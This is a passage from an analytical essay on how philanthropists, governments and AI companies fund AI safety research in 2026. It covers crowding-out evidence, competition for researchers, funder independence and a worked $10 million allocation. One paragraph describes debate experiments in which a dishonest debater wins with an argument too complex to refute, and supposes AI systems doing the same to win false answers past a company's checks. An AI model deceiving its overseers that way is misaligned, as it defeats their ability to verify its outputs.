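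Later studies disagree about the size and even the direction of the effect. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019) reviews two of them. Among more than 13,000 Canadian charities, grants displaced close to 100% of their value in private giving, mostly because charities raised less from events such as gala dinners. A British study of more than 5,000 applications for National Lottery money compared winning and losing charities that had similar scores from the judges. Winning a grant raised a charity's total income, probably by more than the grant itself, and the effect lasted beyond the year of the award. It was strongest for charities with incomes below £1 million.

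The British result may differ because lottery applicants usually asked for money to start a separate new activity, so winners still had to raise their usual income. Other donors can also take a grant as evidence that a charity is good, or find their own gifts more worthwhile once a grant has covered enough of a large fixed cost.

The finding that donors hardly react probably does not carry over to AI safety. Households rarely know which grants their local food bank has won, but a handful of funders supply most of the money for AI safety, and they read one another's announcements. They can respond to a grant by withdrawing or by joining in. The finding about fundraising is more likely to apply, because a director who has won three years of support has less reason to write applications. The lottery study is encouraging for young research groups, many of which are small enough to resemble the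 charities that gained most. A first grant may matter especially to new donors, who know the field less well.

### Public and private research spending

Evidence about research spending is more relevant but less conclusive. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) reviewed 33 sets of results from 35 years of studies, 11 of which reported public money replacing private money overall. Those 11 included nine of the 19 results for laboratories and firms, but only two of the 14 for industries and countries.

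Part of that gap probably comes from the hurricane problem. A promising technology attracts both public and private money, so an industry-wide study may record cooperation when each funder is responding separately to the same opportunity. The same problem arises in AI safety, where governments, companies and philanthropists have all announced more money since 2023. More capable models and worse accidents would explain the rise even if each funder had displaced some of the others' spending.

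David and colleagues also pointed out that officials under pressure to show success may choose projects that companies would have paid for anyway. AI safety funders face the same temptation, because a famous professor with a strong proposal is a safe choice for a reviewer but also the applicant most likely to find money elsewhere.

Two of the studies they covered are relevant to particular AI cases. One found that American semiconductor firms spent less of their own money on research after joining a government-supported consortium, possibly because members no longer had to duplicate one another's work. Similarly, if a shared biology benchmark lets four AI companies stop writing their own, some drop in their spending is a sign that the benchmark is useful. The other study, based on interviews with executives at 25 firms, found that an extra dollar of federal money for energy research led companies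 to spend six cents more of their own. When the government cut a dollar, they spent 44 cents less over three years, so a funder who withdraws cannot assume that others will replace the money.

Most of this research concerns manufacturers, and much of it covers American government contracts, where a firm may expect to sell the resulting product to the government. Nonprofit alignment researchers have no such product to sell. Studies since about 2000 have more often found that subsidies increase companies' own research spending, but they also mostly cover firms that hope to profit from their research.

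### Whether philanthropists fill gaps

Philanthropists often describe their role as paying for what governments neglect. *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities* (Murray, 2012) tested this claim for the 50 American universities that spend the most on research. Murray combined government statistics, a survey of gifts to universities, foundations' tax filings and a database of large individual donations. Philanthropy, including income from past gifts, supplied almost 30% of these universities' annual research money.

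Most of this private giving followed public money. Medicine received 57% of the large gifts that Murray could assign to a field, compared with 35% of federal funding, while the physical sciences received 4% of the gifts and 14% of federal funding. But the Gates Foundation transformed malaria research, which had attracted little money, and private donors gave more than $40 million for stem cell research at Harvard after the Bush administration restricted federal support.

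Murray's figures show where the money went, which is weaker evidence than a study of how donors react to government funding. A donor may give to cancer research because of a relative's illness, without considering the government's budget. A well-funded field can also contain underfunded areas, such as malaria within medicine.

Proposals for the 2026 US federal budget would have taken $30.5 billion from four science agencies, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, while philanthropy gave science an estimated $16.7 billion in 2022. Even all of that philanthropic money would have covered little more than half of the loss. Philanthropists have responded selectively to recent cuts, funding early-career researchers and vulnerable subjects such as climate science. Harvey Fineberg, a former president of the Moore Foundation, said they can "fill gaps, not gulfs", as reported in Physics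 Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026).

In AI safety the proportions are reversed. The $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 is about 20 times the combined lifetime value of the British institute's three grant programmes. Philanthropy could easily replace public grants of this size, so a government could stop making them without an obvious collapse in research. No existing public grant programme could replace Coefficient Giving's funding.

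The order of events was also the reverse of Murray's, because Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety eight years before Britain set up its institute. Earlier private money sometimes draws in public money. *Science Philanthropy's Implications for American Leadership in Innovation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how three foundations organised a 2011 meeting on neuroscience and nanoscience that became the catalyst for the BRAIN Initiative, a large research programme that received government money. But the British government might well have acted on AI safety without the earlier grants, since it set up the institute the year after ChatGPT appeared.

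### Four cases from AI safety

**The Alignment Project.** After reviewing the applications, Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, wrote on Bluesky that about 100 were very promising and that the project was £13–17 million short. Further partners then helped to add £12 million to the original £15 million, so each pound announced at the launch seems to have drawn in another 80p. This is the best evidence of drawing in among the four cases, because the project had identified work it could not afford before the extra money arrived.

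OpenAI, however, might have spent its £5.6 million on outside alignment research anyway. Excluding that money, the figure falls to about 43p in the pound, and it falls further if the other new partners had similar plans. The shortfall also doesn't prove that the promising projects would have gone unfunded, since some applicants could have turned to Coefficient Giving.

The institute could add to what it has published by checking what became of the 41 shortlisted proposals it did not fund and comparing the best of them with the weakest winners, as the lottery study did. With so few projects the answer would be rough, but it would show how many narrowly rejected proposals found another funder.

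Open Philanthropy helped pay for the National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023, which suggests that a philanthropist can bring a public agency, with its reviewers and its reach among universities, into a new subject. The agency's later part in AI Forge fits that explanation, but it would also fit if the agency had already decided to fund AI safety and accepted a contribution towards the cost. Determining which explanation is right would require the agency's spending plans from before the offer.

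The AI Safety Fund, the companies' joint fund, is spending its last money, and no successor has appeared, while philanthropic funding is growing fast. This is consistent with philanthropic money displacing company money, but the companies may have moved their support elsewhere. OpenAI joined the Alignment Project about ten weeks after the fund announced its second-round winners. The fund's change of manager could also explain why nobody organised a third round. Figures on the companies' spending on their own safety teams would help settle the question, but the companies keep them private.

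Five funders supported FAR.AI in 2025, and in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* it argued that having a mixture of donors protects its independence and helps it survive changes in funding. Each grant may have encouraged the next funder to give. Alternatively, Coefficient Giving, which gave by far the most, might have paid for the other funders' projects if they had declined. In that case, their grants added little to FAR.AI's work but left Coefficient Giving with more to spend elsewhere. A list of donors cannot show which happened, because it would look the same either way.

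### Competition for people

Money can also displace work by drawing away the people who do it. Coefficient Giving believes that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them. It encourages its strongest grantees to budget for higher salaries and hopes to find founders among the staff of the leading AI companies. David and colleagues described the economist Austan Goolsbee's finding that higher public spending on research in the United States raised the wages of scientists and engineers, so part of the money went to paying more for the same work.

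The effect could be large in a small field. Suppose 100 researchers cost $300,000 each, or $30 million a year, and new grants raise spending to $45 million. If competition pushes the cost of each researcher to $375,000, the field can employ 120. A 50% increase in spending would then buy only 20% more research time. Training programmes reduce this problem slowly, because newcomers need years to become senior researchers.

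Geoffrey Irving's career shows how people move between funders. The British government recruited him from Google DeepMind as research director of its institute (UKTN, 2024), and he later became the institute's chief scientist. He is now cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, which Coefficient Giving funds. In his departure post, *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that he was returning to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start a nonprofit for alignment research. He called the institute his favourite job to date and said he would continue to advise it.

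Nothing in his account suggests that philanthropic money lured him away. But people seldom give every reason for a move in a farewell post, so the prospect of such money could still have made leaving easier. The grant's effect depends on what he would have done without it. If he would have stayed in London, the government lost its chief scientist because of the grant. If he was going to California anyway, the grant may have kept him in independent research instead of at an AI company.

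The loss also depends on which parts of the job only a government can offer. A nonprofit can do alignment research just as well, but it can't easily give a minister confidential advice. Irving described helping with the technical wording of the commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit, and talking with officials who could act on his advice. By the end he spent about 20% of his time on alignment and the rest advising most of the institute's research teams, particularly on catastrophic risks. His departure therefore reduced the institute's general advice much more than its alignment research.

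Irving argues that independent research adds to what AI companies do. He used to think most of the safety work he cared about belonged inside the companies, but now calls that "a bad take" because they pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies. He told 80,000 Hours that they mostly study models close to today's, while Resolution will look for problems that appear only in much more capable systems. For example, in experiments where people debated physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers, a dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find its flaw. If AI systems did the same, a company that relied on debate to check its models could reward false answers.

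Irving cofounded Resolution, so he has an interest in this argument, but it suggests a sensible test. A move is a gain when the person will do valuable work their old employer would not have supported and somebody nearly as good can take over their old work. It is a loss when the old job needed access that only the government has and the post stays empty or goes to someone much weaker. Irving publicly invited experienced researchers to apply for his job, and the institute's extra £120 million should help it hire. But two colleagues from its alignment team also went to Resolution, and losing several people from a small team at once is harder to recover from than losing only its most senior member.

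Companies can lose people in the same way. When a safety researcher leaves a company to start an independent auditor, the public gains an outside check, but the company may have one fewer person arguing for caution before a release.

### Who spends the money that is saved

Some people in the field welcome public and company money because it frees philanthropists to fund other things. If Britain pays for a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab, Coefficient Giving can instead support groups that officials could not defend funding. Others worry that generous philanthropists let governments and companies spend less on problems they would otherwise have to deal with. Both may be right about different funders, because the effect depends on which funder saves money.

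If a government takes over work that an AI safety foundation was funding, the foundation will probably spend the money it saves on other AI safety work. Coefficient Giving is short of staff time, though, so the grantmaker's hours this frees might help it more than the money. There is no sign yet that Coefficient Giving is leaving biosecurity to governments. Its biosecurity commitments had already more than doubled in 2026, but Britain announced the laboratory only in October, too recently to have changed them much.

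Governments and companies have many other uses for money that philanthropy saves them. In Britain, the Systemic AI Safety Grants never had their expected second phase, and the Alignment Project closed to applications soon after Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution became public. Both events fit the worry that philanthropy displaces government funding. But the government then gave the institute far more than the three programmes had cost and promised £295 million for biological and cyber defence, so its total spending on these risks rose while its grants to outsiders shrank. If philanthropy displaced anything, it was probably those grants, though the departure of staff who ran the Alignment Project is at least as good an explanation.

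The worry applies more to companies, which have their own reasons to pay for tests of dangerous abilities. A philanthropist who offers such tests free probably saves them some money. The grant still makes a difference, because an independent group can publish results that a company could keep private. Philanthropic money is less likely to replace company spending when it funds work that companies don't much want done, such as research on whether they keep their safety promises.

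## How a philanthropist can decide what to fund

A grant to an excellent project can still achieve little if another funder was about to pay for it or nobody was free to do the work. A philanthropist should check for both problems before choosing between a specific hazard and general capacity. The decision has six steps.

1. List what public and company programmes pay for now.
2. Mark what their rules exclude.
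3. Estimate what other funders would have paid.
4. Check whether able people are ready to do the work.
5. Choose a target and a form.
6. Set a date to look again.

The list should include only programmes that still take applications, so in November 2026 it is short. The British institute's systemic grants and Alignment Project are closed, the companies' AI Safety Fund is spending the last of its money, and, according to Manifund, Schmidt Sciences has closed all three of its 2026 safety calls. The largest new public sums will go to British national centres for biology and cybersecurity.

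A programme's terms are a better guide to what it excludes than its subject. Some cybersecurity researchers are excluded even though the field looks crowded, with £130 million from Britain for two cyber centres. A researcher in Nairobi with a new way to secure AI agents would gain little from those centres, and could not apply to Mercor or AI Forge, which require American or British applicants. Funders also commonly exclude salaries after the project ends, organisations without reserves, and lobbying.

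A donor can estimate displacement by asking the grantee and the funders who endorse it. In *Forethought has room for more funding*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should handle advanced AI, addresses the question "Why haven't other funders picked this up?" It says that Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving have evaluated and endorsed it and are pitching it to donors. Two expert funders therefore rate Forethought highly, but they may also find another donor to fund it. The donor could ask both funders how much they would give if no new donor appeared, and ask Forethought what it would cut.

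Forethought also gave evidence that it had people ready to hire. It was in the middle of a hiring round and thought it might want to hire more people than it could afford, so a grant would probably lead to more research within months. If an organisation had failed to fill two posts since spring, the same grant would sit unspent. A donor should therefore ask who would be hired and when they would start.

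A donor should choose the form of a grant according to what is holding the work back. A project grant suits a capable team with a single question, while general support suits a good team whose questions will change. If nobody has the skills, the donor should pay for training. The choice of target depends more on which hazards the donor thinks are worst and on what the donor learned in the first three steps about who else is paying.

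Any decision about what to fund goes out of date as other funders' programmes change. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which covered research and training, had a deadline of 25 January 2026, and Manifund's November list of the funder's open calls includes none for policy. A donor who decided in December 2025 to leave policy to Coefficient Giving would have had an outdated plan within weeks. It is reasonable to review the plan every six months, or sooner if a large programme closes or loses its director.

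### Four strategies

The common view of the field implies that philanthropists should fund general capacity because others fund specific hazards. The best argument for this strategy is that nobody knows which hazard will matter most, and trained people can move to whichever does. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, made a similar argument in 2024, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. He wrote that without the funder's AI grantees, fewer people with AI experience could have helped when ChatGPT appeared, and policymakers would have acted more slowly. He was defending his own grants, but he is right about timing, because training an expert takes longer than the few weeks available after a surprise.

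The main objection to this strategy is that public money goes mainly to hazards only under some definitions, and Coefficient Giving already funds people and organisations on a scale that few newcomers can match. A new donor could easily become the second funder of a group that would have had enough money from the first. The strategy still works if it is based on the difference in grant terms instead of the claim about hazards. Governments and companies very rarely give general support, so a group that Coefficient Giving has turned down or not yet examined has few other places to ask for it.

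Another donor might fund a neglected hazard directly, because the existing programmes are small or slow. The AI Safety Fund invited proposals on synthetic content, but the topic appears in none of its 11 winning titles. By November, no one had publicly reported repeating the laboratory trial of novices with this year's models. A single donor could pay for a repeat without waiting for a government budget or for four companies to agree.

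Governments can easily outspend a philanthropist, as Britain's new biological and cyber package shows. This is a strong objection to a general gift to "biosecurity" but a weak one to funding a specific experiment, because most of the British money will build centres and systems whose first results may be years away. Experts may also have neglected a hazard because they think it minor. The donor should choose a question that someone needs answered by a known date, and ask officials whether they plan to answer it themselves.

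Co-funding a public call suits a donor with money but no staff. More than 150 outside reviewers read applications for the systemic grants, and a donor who adds money at the end gets their judgement at almost no cost. The Alignment Project averaged about £450,000 per project, so OpenAI's £5.6 million paid for roughly 12 more. But the donor also accepts the call's limits, such as short projects and payment in arrears, and the government may quietly reduce its own share. Both problems are easier to solve before the donor commits money. The donor can insist that the public contribution is fixed in writing, pay only for proposals ranked below those that public money can cover, and use its own grant agreement, as the Alignment Project allowed its partners to do.

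The most ambitious strategy is to start organisations and hand them on to public funders. MATS grew from a $250,000 side project, which suggests that early money can have a large effect. Halcyon Futures, which launches and funds new groups in AI safety and security, reports 30 launches and $500 million in later funding, according to Manifund. It doesn't publish how much of that came from governments, so the figure is evidence that new groups can raise money, but weaker evidence that public funders take over their funding.

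An organisation's first funder may also lose control of what the organisation becomes. In 2017 Coefficient Giving gave $30 million to OpenAI, which the Chronicle describes as a little-known nonprofit laboratory at the time. The grant was meant to reduce the risks of AI, but it may have helped build one of the companies that create them. OpenAI now has models so capable that it has paused some of its own training for safety reasons.

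Donors can reduce this danger by paying in stages and by writing the organisation's purpose into its founding documents so that later directors can't easily change it. They also need to plan the hand-over, because public funders are more likely to buy services than to pay an organisation's general costs. FAR.AI's risk assessment for the European Commission is one such service, and a new testing organisation could aim for similar work. The strategy therefore suits groups that test models much more than groups that campaign for laws.

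### Scrutiny, advocacy and policy work

Governments and companies are poor funders of research into their own conduct, and of campaigns to change it. Cari Tuna, Coefficient Giving's cofounder, told Stanford PACS, a centre for the study of philanthropy, that philanthropists are freer to take risks because governments have to justify decisions to voters and businesses answer to shareholders. Berger made a similar point about AI in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He expects government to move more slowly, and said of the companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". Tuna and Berger are both arguing for the importance of their own work, but the AI Safety Fund's calls for proposals support them, since those calls left out the companies' own conduct.

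Scrutiny of companies includes checking whether they keep their promises and protecting employees who report problems. The German GTR foundation has supported one group that does this work, the AI Whistleblower Initiative. Scrutiny of governments is rarer. An outside group with technical staff could compare the AI Security Institute's findings on a model with the failures that users later discover, or check in three years whether the £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab has detected anything. The institute could pay for such a study, but the researchers would then depend on the body they were judging.

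Advocacy has even fewer sources of money. Schmidt Sciences and its partners excluded lobbying from their joint call. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which will not support lobbying or political giving, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. That rule is sensible because people would distrust political money from an AI developer. These restrictions leave campaigns for AI laws to individual donors and a few foundations.

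In the early 2010s many economists believed that zoning rules raised the cost of housing, but almost nobody was organising to change them. With a few small grants to campaigners, Coefficient Giving became, by its own account, the largest funder of the new movement for more homebuilding. Donors who want to do the same for AI should structure their grants carefully, because American tax law penalises a private foundation that earmarks a grant for lobbying but allows general support for a public charity that does some lobbying among other work.

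The objection to all this is that it is undemocratic, because voters can remove a minister but not a billionaire who pays for a campaign. Donors can't fully answer this objection, but they can publish their grants, support research that opponents can check, and fund people who disagree with one another. The problem is also smaller for policy analysis than for campaigning, because a legislator can use a good analysis for any purpose.

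Policy researchers can no longer apply to Coefficient Giving through its governance call, which has closed. The funder still works on AI policy and recently hired Caleb Watney to lead that work in Washington. But researchers its staff have never met will find it harder to get their attention, so small policy groups outside Washington and London are a good place for a new donor to look.

### How funders protect their independence

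A group that criticises AI companies needs to be able to show where its money comes from, and that is becoming harder. The Next Web notes that new philanthropic money comes from the same handful of companies, whether through founders' shares, employees' shares or corporate budgets.

The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, governments, and political parties active in AI policy, according to Manifund. Anthropic began trading on the stock market in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, as reported in WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Astralis can accept none of this money, but its grantees can criticise Anthropic without anyone asking whether Anthropic's staff paid for the criticism.

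Coefficient Giving's policy of 22 October 2026 covers a different conflict of interest, in which a funder owns part of a company that its policy grants could help or harm. Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit AI safety and biosecurity companies. By default, it will now give any shares it receives to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that supplies mosquito nets, so that neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures profits if the companies succeed. The charity will get the shares immediately, but they will not produce cash for some time (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). Coefficient Giving expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars this way before the end of 2027.

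This removes most of the financial motive, but Coefficient Giving has supported the malaria charity for 15 years and presumably wants it to be well funded. The words "by default" also leave room for exceptions. The bigger remaining gap is the donors' own fortunes. Semafor describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new AI wealth. If that happens, Coefficient Giving could depend on people with large AI shareholdings even if it owns none itself.

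Funders also have rules for individual staff. Coefficient Giving recommends that employees refuse gifts from grantees, requires them to disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they can't refuse, and requires approval before they accept outside payment. These rules cover small favours, which matter less here than the source of the main budget.

Anthropic's own fund has the weakest protection. According to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*, it will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so unlike a private foundation, it won't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or file public tax returns. Anthropic has promised to report on what the fund does, but it will decide what to report.

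A donor whose wealth has nothing to do with AI is better placed to fund scrutiny of AI companies. Such a donor can protect the grantee further by paying several years in advance, giving up any right to see findings before publication, and limiting its share of the grantee's budget.

### An example with $10 million

Suppose a donor has $10 million, no staff, and no strong view about which hazard is worst. Four possible uses have public prices.

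The AI Security Institute funded 20 of the 82 proposals shortlisted for its systemic grants. Funding the other 62 at the maximum of £200,000 each would cost £12.4 million (about $16.6 million), and the donor could afford 37 of them. The Alignment Project left 41 shortlisted proposals unfunded. Funding them at its average grant would cost about £18.5 million ($24.7 million), and the donor could afford 16.

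A $10 million general support grant to one organisation would pay for about 11 researchers for three years, at a full cost of $300,000 each a year. It would cover only 14 months of an award as large as the one Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact. The same $10 million in training grants would pay for 168 people to change careers, at BlueDot's average of about $59,000 each.

The next table applies the displacement formula and assumes that none of the four uses attracts money from other funders. "Usefulness" is the value of a dollar spent on each use relative to a dollar of general support for a good organisation. The percentages and usefulness scores are guesses, and the purchases are rounded to the nearest $10 million.

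| Use | Buys | Others would have paid | Additional money | Usefulness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfunded systemic proposals | 37 projects | 20% | $8m | 0.5 | $4.0m |
| Unfunded alignment proposals | 16 projects | 40% | $6m | 0.8 | $4.8m |
| General support | 11 researchers for 3 years | 50% | $5m | 1 | $5.0m |
| Training grants | 168 career changes | 70% | $3m | 1 | $3.0m |

Few foundations pay for research on AI in telecoms or the courts, so funding the systemic proposals would displace little other money. However, the applicants wrote them two years ago about models that developers have since replaced, and some teams will have broken up. The alignment proposals are only about a year old, but Coefficient Giving might fund some of the same people, and Resolution will pass part of its grant to outside researchers.

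Training has the highest displacement. BlueDot has raised $71 million in total, according to its chief executive, but had given away only $9.15 million in grants by 1 November, so another $10 million would probably change little about whom it funds this year.

General support ranks first, but by too little for the donor to trust the order. If others would have provided 52% of the organisation's money instead of 50%, it would tie with the alignment proposals, and nobody can estimate that share to within two points. For an organisation that the large funders avoid, the share might be 20%, which would raise the result to $8 million. For one that Coefficient Giving favours, it might be 80%, which would lower the result to $2 million, the worst of the four. The choice of organisation therefore matters more than the choice between funding organisations and funding projects.

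The age of the systemic proposals could also change the choice. If the applicants updated them and their usefulness rose to 0.8, they would score $6.4 million, the highest score in the table. The donor can easily check how many of these projects are still viable. The institute published only the winners, but it could forward an offer to the 62 other applicants and count how many reply with a revised plan and a named team.

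The table leaves out what other funders do with the money they save. Suppose AI safety foundations spend three-quarters of it on equally useful safety work, while universities and research councils spend theirs on other subjects. General support would then score $8.75 million, training $8.25 million, the alignment proposals $7.8 million and the systemic proposals still $4 million. Training would move from last place to second. But Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its grantmaking, so it might not spend some of the money it saves. In that case, training would fall back again.

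Training grants also lead to salaries that someone else must pay. If half of the 168 recipients went on to research jobs at $300,000 a year, their employers would need about $25 million more each year. A donor who funds training should know who will hire the trainees.

On these figures, a sensible plan is to look first for an organisation that does work the large funders have a reason not to pay for, such as scrutiny of AI companies, and offer it three years of general support. If none has people ready to start, the alignment shortlist is a good second choice. Some of the money could also go to much smaller proposals that reviewers have already checked. This summer, a funding round on grantmaking.ai gave $1 million to 33 of the 91 projects its reviewers had endorsed. At the same average of about $30,000, the other 58 would cost less than $1.8 million. Lightcone Commons imports applications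 from that site, so the donor should first check which of the 58 Lightcone Commons has funded.

### Common errors

Programme names mislead people who don't read the grants. BlueDot began as a trainer in AI safety, but the ten projects it invited applicants to take on with its seed grants in November were all about biosecurity. A donor who can describe a programme's subject but can't list three of its grants is probably relying on its name.

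A second error is to treat announced money as spent. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced $20 million a year for AI safety. According to Manifund, the money seems never to have been paid out, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website. The warning signs are a large total with no list of recipients, and an announcement that is later removed. The Anthropic pledges are more solid, but many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so a group that runs out of money in January can't rely on them.

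Some funding gaps exist for a good reason. A donor may find that nobody has published a detailed test of whether AI can guide a novice through making a particular pathogen, perhaps because several groups considered it and decided that the results would help attackers. If informed funders have each considered an idea and declined it for the same reason, funding it is probably a mistake. If they didn't have time to consider it, the gap may be a real opportunity. A list of grants doesn't show which is the case, so the donor has to ask why the idea wasn't funded.

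The last error occurs when several careful donors leave an area because each sees the others funding it and concludes that its own money is unnecessary. Grants to individuals have come close to this in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund is closed, Coefficient Giving's career-change programme is now at BlueDot, and the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, paused its fellowships for doctoral students this autumn. Individuals now depend heavily on BlueDot, which received more than a third of its $71 million from Coefficient Giving. Funding for individuals has not collapsed, because BlueDot's grants are growing fast, but a change of plan there would affect hundreds of applicants.

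It is a warning sign when several programmes close within a few months and each sends its applicants to the same remaining funder. A donor that wants to leave an area can prevent the worst of the disruption by telling the other funders first and reducing its grants over a year or more.
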